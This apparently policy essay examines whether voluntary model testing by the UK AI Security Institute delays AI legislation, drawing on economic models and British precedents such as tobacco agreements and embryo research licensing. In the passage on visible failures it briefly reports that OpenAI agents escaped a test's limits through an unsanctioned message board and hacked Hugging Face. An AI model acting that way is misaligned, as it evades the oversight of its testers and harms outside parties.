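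The secondary legislation under the cyber bill will be a better guide to AISI's effect on the law. If it requires developers to test models with methods that AISI developed, or gives AISI a defined role in investigating incidents, the years of preparation will have shaped binding rules in a way that was not possible in 2023. Ministers could instead simply extend the existing 24-hour reporting duty to AI, which would require little of AISI's expertise.

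## How voluntary cooperation can displace a law, and what prevents it

When ministers tabled their clause in October 2026, developers had been lending models to AISI for almost three years. That cooperation may have made a law less likely, even if nobody planned it. A bill can slowly lose its urgency while companies cooperate in good faith and ministers sincerely mean to legislate later.

### Fewer visible problems

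AISI's testers can find a flaw that the developer fixes before launch without the public ever hearing about it. If testing makes the problem smaller, that is a fair reason to want less law. But voters and MPs also notice harm more readily than prevented harm. So the better voluntary testing works, the weaker the demand for a statute that would require it to continue if a company changed its mind.

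The American chemical industry used this effect deliberately. The economist Thomas Lyon describes the case in *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* (Regulation, 2003). After a leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal killed thousands of people, a survey by the industry's trade association found that Americans trusted chemical companies about as little as tobacco companies. The association then made its members join Responsible Care, a programme of voluntary improvements in health, safety and environmental performance, partly to forestall government intervention. Lyon argues that such a coordinated effort can persuade politicians that an industry has already dealt with its most urgent problems.

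British ministers have often mentioned AISI when MPs asked them about legislation, so it probably provided some of the same reassurance. That reassurance fades when something goes wrong in public. In July 2026 several OpenAI agents got past the limits of a test by communicating through an unsanctioned message board, then hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter of 4 September from Chi Onwurah, chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, asked whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient. The government tabled its clause about six weeks later. Relying on visible failures to prompt a law is risky, though, because the next failure could do far more damage.

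### Offering just enough

A company that fears a law can try to make it look unnecessary by acting voluntarily. In *Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, Segerson and Miceli (1998) modelled how much a polluter would do for this reason, and the same logic applies to any costly duty.

Let *L* be what the law would cost the company, *p* the chance that the law comes if the company refuses to cooperate, and *c* the cost of cooperating. Refusing costs the company *p* × *L* on average. In the simplest version, cooperating costs *c* and removes the threat altogether. The company therefore cooperates as long as

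*c* ≤ *p* × *L*

If the law would cost the company £100 million and has a 30% chance of passing, the company will accept voluntary measures costing up to £30 million. If the chance falls to 5%, it will accept only £5 million. The company now offers a sixth as much, even though the law would cost it the same and be just as useful.

A government can have good reason to accept such an offer. Suppose that *e* units of safety work cost a company £*e*² million, so that each unit costs more than the last. A law requiring 10 units would cost the company £100 million. If the law has a 30% chance of passing, it delivers 3 units and costs the company £30 million on average. The company would therefore spend up to £30 million to avoid the law, and that sum pays for about 5.5 units with certainty. Any agreement between 3 and 5.5 units is then better for both sides than waiting to see whether the law passes.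 For this reason, *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (Segerson and Miceli, 1997) could show that a mutually beneficial agreement always exists when there is a single company. But the public gets at most 5.5 units instead of 10, and may get little more than 3 if the company bargains well. If the law has only a 5% chance of passing, the range falls to between 0.5 and 2.2 units.

So a minister who accepts a weak agreement may be doing the best they can from a weak position. If there was a mistake, the government made it earlier, by letting a law become less likely.

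In the model, threatening a law also differs from promising one. If the law has a chance *q* of coming even when the company cooperates, cooperation reduces the risk only from *p* to *q*, and the company will pay at most (*p* − *q*) × *L*. With *p* at 30% and *q* at 20%, that is £10 million. A company that is certain a law is coming whatever it does has no reason to cooperate to prevent it, though it might still want to prepare or to influence the wording. Under the British theory of change, companies should cooperate because a law will follow if they don't, but a law will also follow once the state has learned enough. Those two expectations conflict. A government can reduce the conflict by threatening something harsher than the law it has promised, such as a power to halt a release if a company refuses testing.

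Delay also weakens the threat. If the law is three years away and the company discounts future costs by 10% a year, avoiding a 30% chance of paying £100 million is worth only about £22.5 million today.

When several companies are involved, each may hope that the others will do enough to prevent a law. Segerson and Miceli find that this free-riding can make an agreement less likely. Free-riding is harder in frontier AI because there are few leading developers and everyone can see which of them has refused. It will become easier if more companies reach the frontier.

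### When a company can break its word

The simplest version of the model assumes that a company keeps the agreement. *Voluntary agreements under endogenous legislative threats and imperfect enforcement* (Glachant, 2004) drops that assumption, because almost no real agreements of this kind are legally binding. AISI's agreements with developers are not binding either. If a company breaks an agreement, the government can only respond by starting work on the law.

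In this version, the company complies only if

*C(B)* ≤ *δ* × [*C(L)* + *x*]

*C(B)* is the cost of keeping the agreement, *C(L)* is the cost of obeying the law and *x* is what the company would spend on lobbying to weaken it. The discount factor *δ*, a number between 0 and 1, reflects how much the company cares about later costs. If a law would cost £100 million and the lobbying £10 million, a company with a *δ* of 0.8 would keep an agreement costing up to £88 million, and one with a *δ* of 0.4 would keep one costing only up to £44 million. An impatient company may sign an agreement it never intends to keep, just to postpone the law. A developer that thinks the next two years will decide who leads the industry probably has a low *δ*.

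Glachant's model also contains the best argument for voluntary agreements. Lobbying weakens the law that a legislature passes, so comparing an agreement with an ideal law is unfair. If the government could enforce it perfectly, an agreement would always be better than the law, because the company would do more to save the cost of lobbying. Without perfect enforcement, either can be better, and the agreement never reaches the best level for society.

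Kyle's planned bill would have required roughly what companies had already agreed to do, so the public lost little without it as long as the companies kept cooperating. But the threat of such a bill also gives companies little reason to cooperate, because a company that already shares its models would have to do almost nothing more under it. When Kyle assured MPs in December 2024 that testing would not become stricter, he made the bill easier to accept but less useful as a reason to cooperate.

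The dates of the agreements also don't fit the model well. Anthropic signed its memorandum with the government in February 2025, the same month that ministers postponed the bill. OpenAI signed in July, a month after reports of a longer delay. If fear of a law had been the main motive, companies should have become less willing to sign as the law became less imminent. Signing may have helped persuade ministers that they could wait, which would be a clear case of cooperation displacing a law, but no public evidence shows such a bargain. A simpler explanation is that cooperation had few drawbacks for the companies and gave them expert testing and a good reputation. If so, their willingness in 2025 is weak evidence of what they would do when the drawbacks grew, as they did in September 2026 when the White House objected.

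### Evidence from other industries

Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) argue in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* that citizens will campaign for a law only if it would bring them enough, beyond what companies already do voluntarily, to outweigh the cost of organising, gathering information and lobbying. For example, if a strict law is worth £50 million to the public and a campaign for it costs £10 million, companies must voluntarily provide £40 million of benefits to make the campaign not worth running. If the campaign costs £35 million, they need to provide only £15 million.

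The paper tests part of this on releases of toxic chemicals in the United States. It uses growing membership of conservation groups as a sign that regulation had become more likely, and finds that companies reduced their releases in response. This supports the claim that the threat of regulation leads companies to act voluntarily. It is weaker evidence that voluntary action then prevents a law, which must also be true for cooperation to displace legislation. Membership may also rise where customers and employees care more about pollution, and their pressure could have reduced releases too.

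Lyon thinks this kind of self-regulation is unlikely to harm the public, because dissatisfied citizens can still campaign with the resources they saved. That assumes they can tell whether the companies are doing enough. This is harder with AI than with river pollution, which anyone with the right equipment can measure, because outsiders cannot repeat AISI's most sensitive tests. But the tests AISI does publish reduce the resources a campaign needs, since MPs and charities no longer have to find out for themselves what AI models can do. In the model, companies then have to offer more to prevent a law.

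The threat of legislation also made companies willing to regulate themselves in European environmental policy, according to Héritier and Eckert (2008). Their paper, *New Modes of Governance in the Shadow of Hierarchy*, examined whether industry self-regulation needs a "shadow of hierarchy", meaning a government that could step in. This is useful evidence about motives, but a study of one policy area cannot show how often threats fail elsewhere. Segerson's (2018) review, *Voluntary Pollution Control under Threat of Regulation*, cites several scholars who think voluntary approaches work best when backed by a strong threat, but it also sets out the disadvantages of relying on threats.

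According to Lyon, American agencies tended to set up voluntary programmes when there was no serious threat of regulation, because political resistance had ruled out anything stronger. President Clinton's administration proposed energy taxes in early 1993, dropped them by June, and later that year presented a climate plan built on subsidies and voluntary programmes. Lyon argues that the prospect of such a programme can make a law less likely, since an industry has more reason to fight a proposal if defeating it brings free help from the government.

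AISI has been in both situations. Sunak's government created it while declining to legislate, an arrangement similar to the American programmes. After Labour promised a law in 2024, AISI worked for a while under something like a real threat of legislation, until the bill disappeared. Lyon's point about free help applies only weakly to Britain, because AISI would test companies' models with or without a law.

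### A tester that needs to be welcome

AISI has to ask developers for access to each new model, so its staff have reason to avoid angering them. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes AISI as "treading a delicate path" while calls for regulation grow louder.

This dependence could affect a law even if AISI acts in good faith and reports every result honestly. Ministers rely on AISI for advice about what a law should contain. Its directors may hesitate to recommend a duty that a developer strongly opposes when they need access to that developer's next model within weeks. They may also value their informal conversations with developers and worry that a law would make developers communicate through lawyers instead. Ministers have the same problem on a larger scale, because they want the companies' investment as well as access to their models.

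Lyon observes that voluntary programmes give agency staff a continuing role, which might lead them to defend the programme against a stricter replacement. AISI staff probably have the opposite motive, since a legal right to test models would make the institute more important. AISI has also shown that it will say unwelcome things, both in its published account of Mythos 5's attack and in its letter to Burnham. Dependence on goodwill is a real risk, but nobody has yet shown that it has affected British policy.

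### Matt Clifford's move to Anthropic

People who move between government and developers can weaken the case for a law in subtler ways. An official who hopes for a job at a company may be more lenient with it, and a former official can tell the company what ministers fear and what they would settle for.

Matt Clifford wrote the government's AI action plan and advised the prime minister on AI until 2025. He had chaired ARIA, the state funder of high-risk research, since it began. Anthropic's appointment of Clifford became public on 2 September 2026. According to The Stack's *UK's ARIA chair and former AI tsar joins Anthropic*, he would lead the company's work with governments outside North America, and at first he intended to keep the ARIA post.

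Officials had known since 31 July. The science minister, McDonald (2026), told Onwurah in a letter that officials had agreed safeguards with the department's most senior civil servant in August. Clifford would stay out of decisions that could benefit Anthropic, and nobody could use information from his ARIA role to the company's advantage. Anthropic added that ARIA's executives, not its chair, decided on procurement and on spending within programmes (Figueiredo, 2026, *Anthropic insists job for UK innovation agency chair won't cause any conflict*).

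Onwurah called the arrangement a "clear conflict of interest" on 4 September. Clifford decided to resign two days later and announced it on 7 September, when the arrangement had been public for five days. Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026) reported him saying that he did not want to distract from ARIA's work. The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job* noted that the Guardian had instead said pressure from senior MPs forced him out.

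McDonald let Clifford stay until 6 November while the department looked for a successor, under five stricter safeguards:

- He would take no part in discussions or decisions that could give Anthropic a disproportionate benefit, even indirectly through their effect on the wider AI sector.
- He would keep sensitive government information confidential, and ARIA would control what it shared about Anthropic and the sector.
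- ARIA would agree no partnerships with Anthropic during the period.
- He would not use the post to support Anthropic's interests, fundraising or public profile.
- He would raise a concern if Anthropic took a public position that might conflict with his duties at ARIA.

ARIA had to report to the department every fortnight on how it was using these measures. McDonald also asked officials to consider strengthening how the department manages conflicts of interest.

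These rules are sensible for protecting ARIA's grants, but they do much less about displacement because they mostly govern what Clifford did as ARIA's chair. He took his knowledge of how the government thinks to Anthropic, where his job was to deal with governments. The review of conflict rules covers the business department, while AISI belongs to the Cabinet Office. The case shows how easily someone can move between government and a developer. But ARIA neither tests frontier models nor writes laws about them, and there is no evidence that Clifford influenced AISI's access or the fate of the bill.

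Sunak joined Anthropic before Clifford did. In September 2025 the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments' *Business Appointment Application* (2025) advised him on a paid post as a senior adviser to the company, less than two years after he had warned against letting AI companies mark their own homework. The government has since replaced that committee with a new system. openDemocracy's *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK's sovereign AI* calls for a legally required cooling-off period for people who leave policymaking for the industry.

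A cooling-off period makes sense for ministers and senior advisers, who know the government's negotiating position. Applying it to AISI's testers as well would hurt recruitment. AISI hired some of its best early staff from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and fewer would come if they could not go back. Barring former officials from lobbying on frontier AI for two years would deal with most of the problem while leaving testers free to take research jobs.

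### How expertise could bring a law closer

The institute that reassures ministers can also make a law easier to pass. Officials who understand testing need less time to write a clause and can avoid expensive, pointless requirements. In the model, this reduces *L* and may raise *p*, because companies fight a cheaper law less hard. Suppose a clumsy law would cost a developer £200 million and has a 10% chance of passing, while a well-drafted one would cost £100 million and has a 30% chance. The well-drafted law would cost half as much but supports £30 million of voluntary effort instead of £20 million, so a harsher proposal is not always a better threat.

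Expertise also makes government less dependent on industry. Héritier and Eckert observe that politicians let private companies shape policy in technical fields because the companies know more. A minister with a hundred specialists can check a developer's claim that a rule is unworkable. Those specialists can also argue for a rule inside government, as AISI's directors may have done in November 2026. The October clause's power to inspect AI companies would not be a credible threat if no one in government could carry out an inspection.

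Cooperation can also make a law look practical. In 1987 governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve production of CFCs, chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The following year DuPont, the largest producer, volunteered to stop making them entirely. In 1990 governments tightened the agreement to phase out CFCs by 2000, a change many people credited to DuPont's decision. Lyon explains that DuPont had shown regulators that the change would cost less than they expected. DuPont also led in developing substitutes, so it gained from a rule that hurt its competitors. Developers that have submitted models to AISI for years have similarly shown that a duty to submit is practical.

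Up to the summer of 2026, the British record better supports the view that voluntary cooperation displaces a law than the view that expertise leads to one. Expertise makes a law easier to write and enforce, but problems with drafting or enforcement were not what had stopped the bill. A government that doubts whether it wants a law will not pass one just because it has become easier to draft, which is why commitment devices matter.

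### Devices that keep a promised law alive

No British government can stop a later Parliament from changing its mind. A commitment device can only make the change slower, more visible or more embarrassing.

| Device | What it would mean for frontier AI | Britain in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Legal duties begin when a test result or a refusal to cooperate meets a condition set in advance | Not adopted; ministers judge whether their own 2024 conditions are met |
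| Expiry date | Voluntary testing gives way to a legal duty on a fixed day | Not adopted |
| Enabling power | Parliament lets ministers impose duties later through secondary legislation | Proposed in the cyber bill for suppliers to essential services, but not yet law |
| Statutory footing for the tester | An Act establishes AISI and protects it from closure | Promised but not delivered |
| Separate tester and regulator | AISI tests models and another body enforces the rules | AISI doesn't enforce, and no regulator does so for frontier developers in general |

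An Act could impose duties when a model reaches a certain score on a test of dangerous abilities. The duties would then take effect when the danger appeared, without waiting for a minister to propose a law. But a company can avoid a bad score by not submitting its model, so the Act would have to treat a missing test as a failed one. AISI's staff would also know that one more successful run by the model could bring the duties into force, and ministers might press them to interpret the result generously. Publishing the method in advance would make a generous interpretation harder.

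A trigger based on scores gives companies no reward for cooperating, because a very capable model will set it off no matter how much its developer has cooperated. To encourage cooperation, the trigger has to depend on conduct, such as withholding a model or hiding an incident. It should also apply only to the company responsible. If one company's refusal led to duties for every developer, those that had always cooperated would face new duties because of a rival's decision.

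The timing of the penalty matters too. In a study of farm pollution, Segerson and Wu (2006) found that the success of such a threat depends on its design and on whether the regulator can apply the penalty retroactively. If a fine for withholding a model starts only when a regulator notices, the company keeps whatever it gained by launching early. An Act could avoid this by counting the fine from the day of launch, which would be fair as long as Parliament had passed the rule beforehand.

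*Voluntary vs. Mandatory Approaches to Nonpoint Pollution Control* (1998) considers a voluntary period followed by mandatory controls if it fails. Whether the voluntary period is worthwhile depends partly on how costly the mandatory rules would be to run and how likely they are to follow a failure, so an expiry date for the voluntary period does little if everyone expects ministers to extend it.

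Kyle's promise in November 2024 to legislate within a year was a deadline of this kind. Nothing happened when the year ended, because no one lost anything if he missed it. An expiry date in an Act can work better. In 2014 Parliament rushed through a law that made phone and internet companies keep data on their customers' communications, and set it to expire at the end of 2016. The government badly wanted to keep those powers, so it got a full replacement through Parliament a month before they expired.

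Ministers had something to lose in 2016, but if AISI's voluntary agreements expired, the institute would lose access to models and companies would be spared some work, so the loss would fall on the wrong party. It would be better for Parliament to legislate now for a duty to submit models, which would take effect on a fixed date, say in two years, unless both Houses voted to postpone it. The duty would then apply by default. A government with a large majority could still win a vote to postpone, though it would have to explain itself in public.

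**Enabling powers.** The October clause is the closest Britain has come to adopting any of these devices. It would make the threat more believable, since ministers can usually write secondary legislation in months. But the power fails if ministers never use it. In 2017 Parliament required pornography sites to check their users' ages but left ministers to bring the rules into force, and in 2019 ministers abandoned them. An unused power may even help to displace a law, because ministers can point to it when asked why they have not acted. Parliament could guard against this by requiring ministers to make the rules by a certain date, instead of only allowing them to.

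In September, peers proposed an emergency power to shut down dangerous AI systems. Kelly reported the objection that this would solve only half the problem, because British firms also need to rely less on foreign technology. That reliance makes the threat of a shutdown less credible, because developers know that ministers will hesitate to switch off a system that British hospitals and banks use every day. A smaller penalty that ministers would really impose may influence developers more.

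An Act could give AISI a statutory purpose and stop ministers from closing it quietly. This would protect its expertise but would not by itself make regulation more likely. A permanent institute with no power over companies might make the voluntary system look complete, and ministers could say they had legislated on AI. The Act would do more if it also gave AISI a right to obtain models and required it to tell Parliament each year which companies had refused. MPs would then not have to wait for a newspaper to uncover the refusals. Ministers could still weaken AISI by cutting its budget.

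The business committee wants a regulator separate from AISI, which does the testing. Such a regulator could also help commit the government to binding rules, because its officials' jobs would depend on having rules to enforce. That would counteract AISI's interest in keeping companies friendly. But if the regulator had to rely on AISI's experts, it would also depend indirectly on companies' goodwill.

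Governments can also give companies a reason to want the promised law. In the early 2000s the Bush administration told American companies that cutting greenhouse gases early would earn them credits if Congress ever made cuts compulsory. The credits were worthless without a law, so companies that expected to earn them gained a reason to support one. Britain could similarly promise AI developers that tests they submit their models to now will count towards their duties under a future Act. Lyon warns that the American companies had an incentive to claim credit for cuts they would have made anyway, and a developer could do the same with tests that required almost nothing of it.

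## Earlier British cases of voluntary oversight before a law

British governments relied on voluntary oversight long before AISI, with very different results. Compulsory rules followed within two years in genetic engineering and within six in embryo research. For three decades, ministers made agreements with tobacco companies about their advertising, until Parliament banned it. The Public Health Responsibility Deal of 2011, under which companies chose their own health pledges, ended without leading to a general law. The Takeover Panel, which polices company takeovers, ran for 38 years without a statute and had a good reputation.

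### Embryo research and the threat of a ban

Louise Brown, the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), was born in Oldham in July 1978. IVF fertilises eggs outside the body, so it also gave scientists human embryos to study, and no British law limited what they could do with them. In 1982 ministers asked a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock for advice. It reported in July 1984 and recommended a statutory authority to license clinics and research, and a ban on research on embryos more than 14 days after fertilisation.

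*The politics of human embryo research and the motivation to achieve PGD* (Theodosiou and Johnson, 2011) uses archives to trace how voluntary licensing began when many politicians wanted embryo research banned. Most peers who spoke in a debate on 31 October 1984 were hostile to the research. Within a week, officials at the Medical Research Council (MRC), a public funder of medical research, were discussing voluntary licensing with the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists. One of their memos reported that Norman Fowler, the minister responsible for health, was worried about pressure for a moratorium and was expected to ask for urgent self-regulation. In December the MP Enoch Powell introduced a bill to ban embryo research, and on 15 February 1985 it passed its second reading by 238 votes to 66. The MRC and the Royal College set up their Voluntary Licensing Authority in March,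 and Powell's bill ran out of time in June.

The authority was small and cost only £82,000 in its first year (Hansard, 1986). Clinics and researchers applied for licences with specific proposals, and members normally visited applicants before deciding, according to *Joint Medical Research Council and RCOG Voluntary Licensing Authority* in the AIM25 archive catalogue. The authority had no legal power to close a clinic that worked without a licence. Its founders meant it to last only until the government legislated.

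That probably took longer than they expected. The government consulted in December 1986, and 70% of responses supported a statutory body of the kind Warnock had proposed, according to Progress Educational Trust's *How Did We Get Here*, an account of a talk by the doctor Peter Braude. The government published a White Paper in November 1987. In December 1988 the authority changed the first word of its name from "Voluntary" to "Interim". The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act received Royal Assent in November 1990, five years and eight months after the voluntary authority began, and the statutory authority followed in 1991.

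Kenneth Clarke, the health secretary, told MPs in April 1990 that the interim body had started work "at our request". He said it had shown that "an effective system of licensing embryo research and IVF can be maintained", and that he knew of no complaints about it (Hansard (1990)). His department had also paid Jennifer Gunning, the body's secretary until the previous summer, to survey other countries' laws. The body's experience therefore informed the Act, mostly by showing that the design would work. The main design came from Warnock's report, which was written before the body existed.

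It could not settle whether research on embryos was right, the question that divided Parliament. The government gave MPs and peers a free vote on whether to permit or prohibit the research, and in April 1990 the Commons voted for it by 364 to 193. Theodosiou and Johnson attribute much of the change since 1985 to a campaign that presented embryo research as a way to prevent inherited disease. Five days before the Commons vote, a team at Hammersmith Hospital announced the first pregnancies after genetic testing of embryos. They also argue that Powell's threat had first pushed scientists to work on such tests. These histories come from the side that won, as Johnson and Braude both took part in the campaign.

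Critics of the delay included Braude, who described Britain as "procrastinating" while IVF advanced elsewhere. Clarke disagreed, and thought each round of discussion had opened up more common ground. He may have been right about a law on the status of the human embryo, since Parliament would probably have chosen a ban if it had voted in early 1985.

### Genetic engineering and the 1978 regulations

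In 1974 a group of leading biologists called for a halt to some experiments that combined genes from different organisms, because nobody knew whether the results would be dangerous. The Medical Research Council told its staff to comply. A. J. Taylor notes in *Regulatory Oversight of the Use of Genetically Modified Organisms* that this was unusual, because safety rules have mostly followed disasters, whereas these scientists asked for a pause before anyone had been hurt.

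A working party under Sir Robert Williams then wrote a safety code for laboratories. On 5 August 1976 the education secretary, Fred Mulley, accepted its general principles, including a central group of advisers. Laboratories would cooperate voluntarily "in the first instance", and the government could consider specific legal controls later "in the light of experience" (Hansard (1976)). Sunak's ministers said something very similar about AI in 2023. Unlike them, Mulley also announced regulations that would make laboratories give notice of their experiments, and left only the decision on stricter controls until there was more experience.

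Ministers named the first members of the Genetic Manipulation Advisory Group in December 1976. Most were scientists, and two worked for Beecham and ICI, which had an interest in the technology. Employee representatives were to join later (Hansard 1976). The group assessed the hazards of proposed experiments and advised laboratories on precautions.

Companies worried about showing their plans to outsiders. In December 1977 the group began a trial in which only members who had signed a declaration of confidentiality and had no conflicting interest could see commercially sensitive proposals. One MP accused the chairman of banning trade union representatives as a result (Hansard, 1978). In June 1978 another MP asked about companies' reluctance to notify the group voluntarily. Hansard's *Genetic engineering and manipulation* (1978) records that the group had held talks with six firms, including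 Glaxo and Pfizer. The education secretary, by then Shirley Williams, had no reason to think that any laboratory was failing to notify. Notification became compulsory on 1 August 1978, less than 20 months after ministers named the group's first members.

The government could move quickly because it did not need a new Act. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 already required employers to protect workers and the public as far as was reasonably practicable, and let ministers add regulations. Once laboratories had to report their experiments, inspectors from the Health and Safety Executive could visit and use the advisory group's guidance to judge whether an employer had met that duty. This is the clearest British example of voluntary guidance becoming enforceable, and it did not require giving the advisers the power to punish anyone. If Parliament passed the general duty on AI developers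 that the business committee proposed in November 2026, and a separate regulator enforced it, that regulator could use AISI's guidance in the same way.

The 1978 regulations covered the making of modified organisms but not their later use, a gap that an MP had complained about before they took effect. When the same MP suggested licensing laboratories, Williams replied that licensing would be premature until there was experience of the regulations. A committee under the Health and Safety Commission replaced the advisory group in 1984, and ministers replaced the regulations in 1989. The new regulations covered industrial use and release into the environment, and required 90 days' notice before a release. They also made the advisory group's earlier advice on risk assessment and local safety committees legally binding.

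Some rules became lighter at the same time. Companies no longer had to give advance notice of every large-scale industrial use, because experience suggested that much of it was safe. Taylor, who worked for the Health and Safety Executive and so had an interest in praising its system, thought the rules had let the technology develop "without hindrance" while keeping safety standards high.

The case is also reassuring about early definitions. By the late 1980s officials considered the 1978 definition of genetic manipulation out of date and replaced it, but they had managed with it for about a decade. Part of its wording lasted much longer. *Are null segregants new combinations of heritable material* suggests that the phrase "new combinations of heritable material" may have first appeared in the British regulations, and finds similar phrases in later European law and an international treaty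 on biosafety.

### Thirty years of tobacco agreements

Britain already had ample evidence about smoking when it chose voluntary agreements. The Royal College of Physicians had published its report on smoking and health in 1962. According to ASH's *Key dates in tobacco regulation*, a 1970 report to the World Health Organization's assembly called for an end to cigarette advertising. The health secretary, Sir Keith Joseph, preferred to negotiate with the industry, and the first agreement followed in 1971.

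Successive governments gradually tightened the terms. In April 1991 a minister told MPs that a new agreement would extend the ban on posters visible from schools to those visible from playgrounds, and cited this as evidence that the voluntary system still worked (Hansard (1991)). That October another minister, Stephen Dorrell, called the evidence that an advertising ban would reduce smoking "equivocal". He noted that the share of people who smoked had fallen from 45% in 1974 to 32% (Hansard (1991)). Taxes, health warnings and better public knowledge could all have contributed to the fall, so it is weak evidence of the agreements' effect.

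MPs debated a private member's bill on tobacco advertising in May 1994 while ministers were working on another voluntary agreement. One backbencher noted that it would be the eleventh since 1971 (Hansard (1994)). Ministers published the agreement on 21 December (Hansard (1995)). The timing fits the idea that voluntary agreements displace laws, though a government that opposed a ban might have blocked the bill even without an agreement.

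Compliance seems to have been good. In July 1995 a minister reported that the committee monitoring the agreements had found the industry was still honouring its commitments (Hansard (1995)). But the committee was checking companies against terms that they had helped to negotiate and that still allowed them to advertise cigarettes.

The decisive change came when Labour won the 1997 election with a commitment to ban tobacco advertising, as the health secretary Alan Milburn later reminded MPs (Hansard, *Tobacco Advertising and Promotion Bill*). The ban still took more than five years. Ministers first supported a ban across the European Union, which the European Court of Justice struck down in October 2000. That year the Commons health committee called for an end to the voluntary agreements. Its chairman said tobacco companies had "run rings around governments for years", the BMJ reported.

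MPs debated a government bill in January 2001. A Conservative opponent pointed out that smoking had fallen by nearly 40% between 1970 and 1997, when governments had relied largely on voluntary agreements, and had risen since (Hansard (2001)). The bill ran out of time before that year's election. In July 2001, Lord Clement-Jones, the Liberal Democrat peer who would complain in 2026 that ministers had dropped their promise on AI, introduced a replacement in the Lords. The government took it up, and it cleared the Commons on 21 October 2002 (*Hansard references* for the Act) and became law the following month.

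### The Responsibility Deal and its evaluation

The coalition government launched the Public Health Responsibility Deal in 2011 to improve diet, drinking, exercise and health at work in England. The government did not intend it as preparation for a law. Andrew Lansley, the health secretary, promised "more progress, more quickly, with less cost than legislation", a claim quoted in *Comparative institutional analysis for public health*. Companies and other organisations chose from a list of pledges, submitted plans and reported on their own progress each year, and 776 eventually signed up.

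Industry had a large part in writing the pledges. Knai, Petticrew and colleagues (2018), in *The Public Health Responsibility Deal*, counted 16 representatives of major industries and one academic among the 21 members of the group that oversaw the deal. In the alcohol network, 11 of the 15 members, including the chair, came from alcohol companies or trade associations. Six health organisations, including the British Medical Association, withdrew from that network before the launch because they thought companies' interests were coming first.

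Knai and colleagues brought together an independent evaluation that ran from 2012 to 2015. The evaluators set out the steps by which a pledge was supposed to improve health, and checked each one. They used this approach because they had no comparable population without the deal and no good measurements from before it began, so they could not simply measure whether public health had improved. They reviewed research on whether the pledged actions were effective, read companies' plans and progress reports, interviewed participants, and studied how individual organisations carried out their pledges.

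Most pledges failed at an early step. Partners preferred to give customers information, which earlier research had found to have little effect. The food pledges left out the most effective measures, such as changing prices and restricting marketing. The evaluators also estimated how many of the reported actions the deal had probably caused, and how many the organisations were taking already:

| Network | Share of actions the deal probably brought about |
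|---|---|
| Food | 26% |
| Physical activity | 15% |
| Alcohol | 11% |
| Health at work | 7% |

These shares are estimates, since companies reported unevenly and nobody can be sure what they would have done without the pledges. But participants gave similar accounts, and one person from business guessed that 99% of the pledges described what people were doing anyway.

Companies faced no penalty for staying out or for doing badly, and some food businesses said they would prefer regulation because it would also bind their competitors. Knai and colleagues concluded that the deal had not met its objectives and might have delayed regulation in some areas. Their evidence is much stronger for the missed objectives than for the delay, because it comes mainly from what companies pledged and did, not from how ministers decided against particular laws. *How commerce influences health and oral health*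 quotes a harsher view from other researchers, who thought government leadership "counts for little in the absence of sanctions".

The deal ran until 2015, according to *The Effectiveness of Partnerships With Commercial Actors to Improve Food Environments*. Parliament later addressed some specific problems, for example with a levy on sugary drinks from 2018, but never turned the pledges as a whole into law.

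AISI would do better than the deal on the evaluators' main test. Developers check their own models anyway, but they seem unlikely to have given a government versions with the safeguards off if no institute had asked. AISI's staff also choose their own tests. AISI is more like the deal on access, because a developer can refuse it without penalty.

### The Takeover Panel

The Panel on Takeovers and Mergers began work in 1968. Its rules were meant to ensure that shareholders were treated fairly when one company tried to buy another, but they had no legal force until 20 May 2006. Lawyers Weekly (2006) suggested that London might be one of the few financial centres that could run so efficiently under rules without legal force.

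The Panel worked largely because the bankers and lawyers who handled takeovers in London needed its goodwill for their next deal. Other firms could also refuse to work with anyone who broke its rules. Most of its rulings concerned deals still under way, so it had to rule quickly.

The Takeover Panel's voluntary system gained a statute because the EU's Takeovers Directive required member states to have a legal framework, and Britain had to comply by May 2006. Nobody had concluded that the system was failing. The Panel's main concern was to keep what it had, and its *PCP 2005/5* (2005) listed features to preserve, including its independence, control over its own procedures and its relationship with the companies it oversaw. The Panel also wanted to minimise the risk that companies would use lawsuits as a tactic during a bid. Euromoney's *UK Takeover Panel confident about EU directive implementation*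 reported that the Panel's chairman expected its daily work to be "largely unaffected". The *Companies Act 2006 Explanatory Notes* confirm that the Panel kept considerable autonomy.

So a long voluntary period is not always a sign of failure. But the Panel's good reputation rests mostly on the opinions of people in or near the business, and the Panel never had an independent evaluation like the one that badly damaged the Responsibility Deal.

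### What separates the cases

| Case | Who held the expertise | Was a law promised at the start? | Industry opposition to a law | What triggered the statute | Did the voluntary period shape it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic engineering, 1976–78 | Scientists, some of them from companies | Yes for notification; stricter control left open | Mild; companies feared for their secrets | A planned regulation under an existing Act | Yes; the group's guidance became the inspectors' standard |
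| Embryo research and IVF, 1985–90 | Doctors and scientists | An official inquiry had recommended one, and the founders expected it | Weak among researchers, who feared a ban | Warnock's report and pressure from opponents of research | Partly; it showed that licensing worked |
| Tobacco advertising, 1971–2002 | Doctors and health researchers outside the agreements | No | Strong | A change of government in 1997 | Mainly as something to replace |
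| Responsibility Deal, 2011–15 | Public health researchers, with little say in the pledges | No; ministers offered it instead of a law | Mixed; some food businesses wanted regulation | No general law followed | There was no general law to shape |
| Takeover Panel, 1968–2006 | Bankers, lawyers and investors | No | Little, provided the system stayed the same | An EU directive | Yes; the Act preserved most of the system |

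Stronger evidence did not bring binding rules sooner in these cases. The evidence about smoking was far stronger in 1971 than the evidence about genetic engineering was in 1976, yet the tobacco statute took 31 years and the genetic engineering regulations took two. In 1991 ministers were still asking for better evidence that an advertising ban would work, and a government that doesn't want a law can usually find some remaining uncertainty to cite.

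The people under oversight also had very different interests. Embryo researchers needed a law because the likely alternative was a ban on their work. In the 1990 debate the Labour MP Jo Richardson said that scientists and doctors were themselves calling for legislation. Genetic engineers had paused some of their own experiments and needed agreed rules before they could resume. Tobacco companies could only lose from a ban on advertising, so they benefited from every year that voluntary agreements continued. Frontier developers are somewhere in between. OpenAI and Microsoft have asked for legislation, but no developer in Britain faces a threat like Powell's bill if Parliament does nothing.

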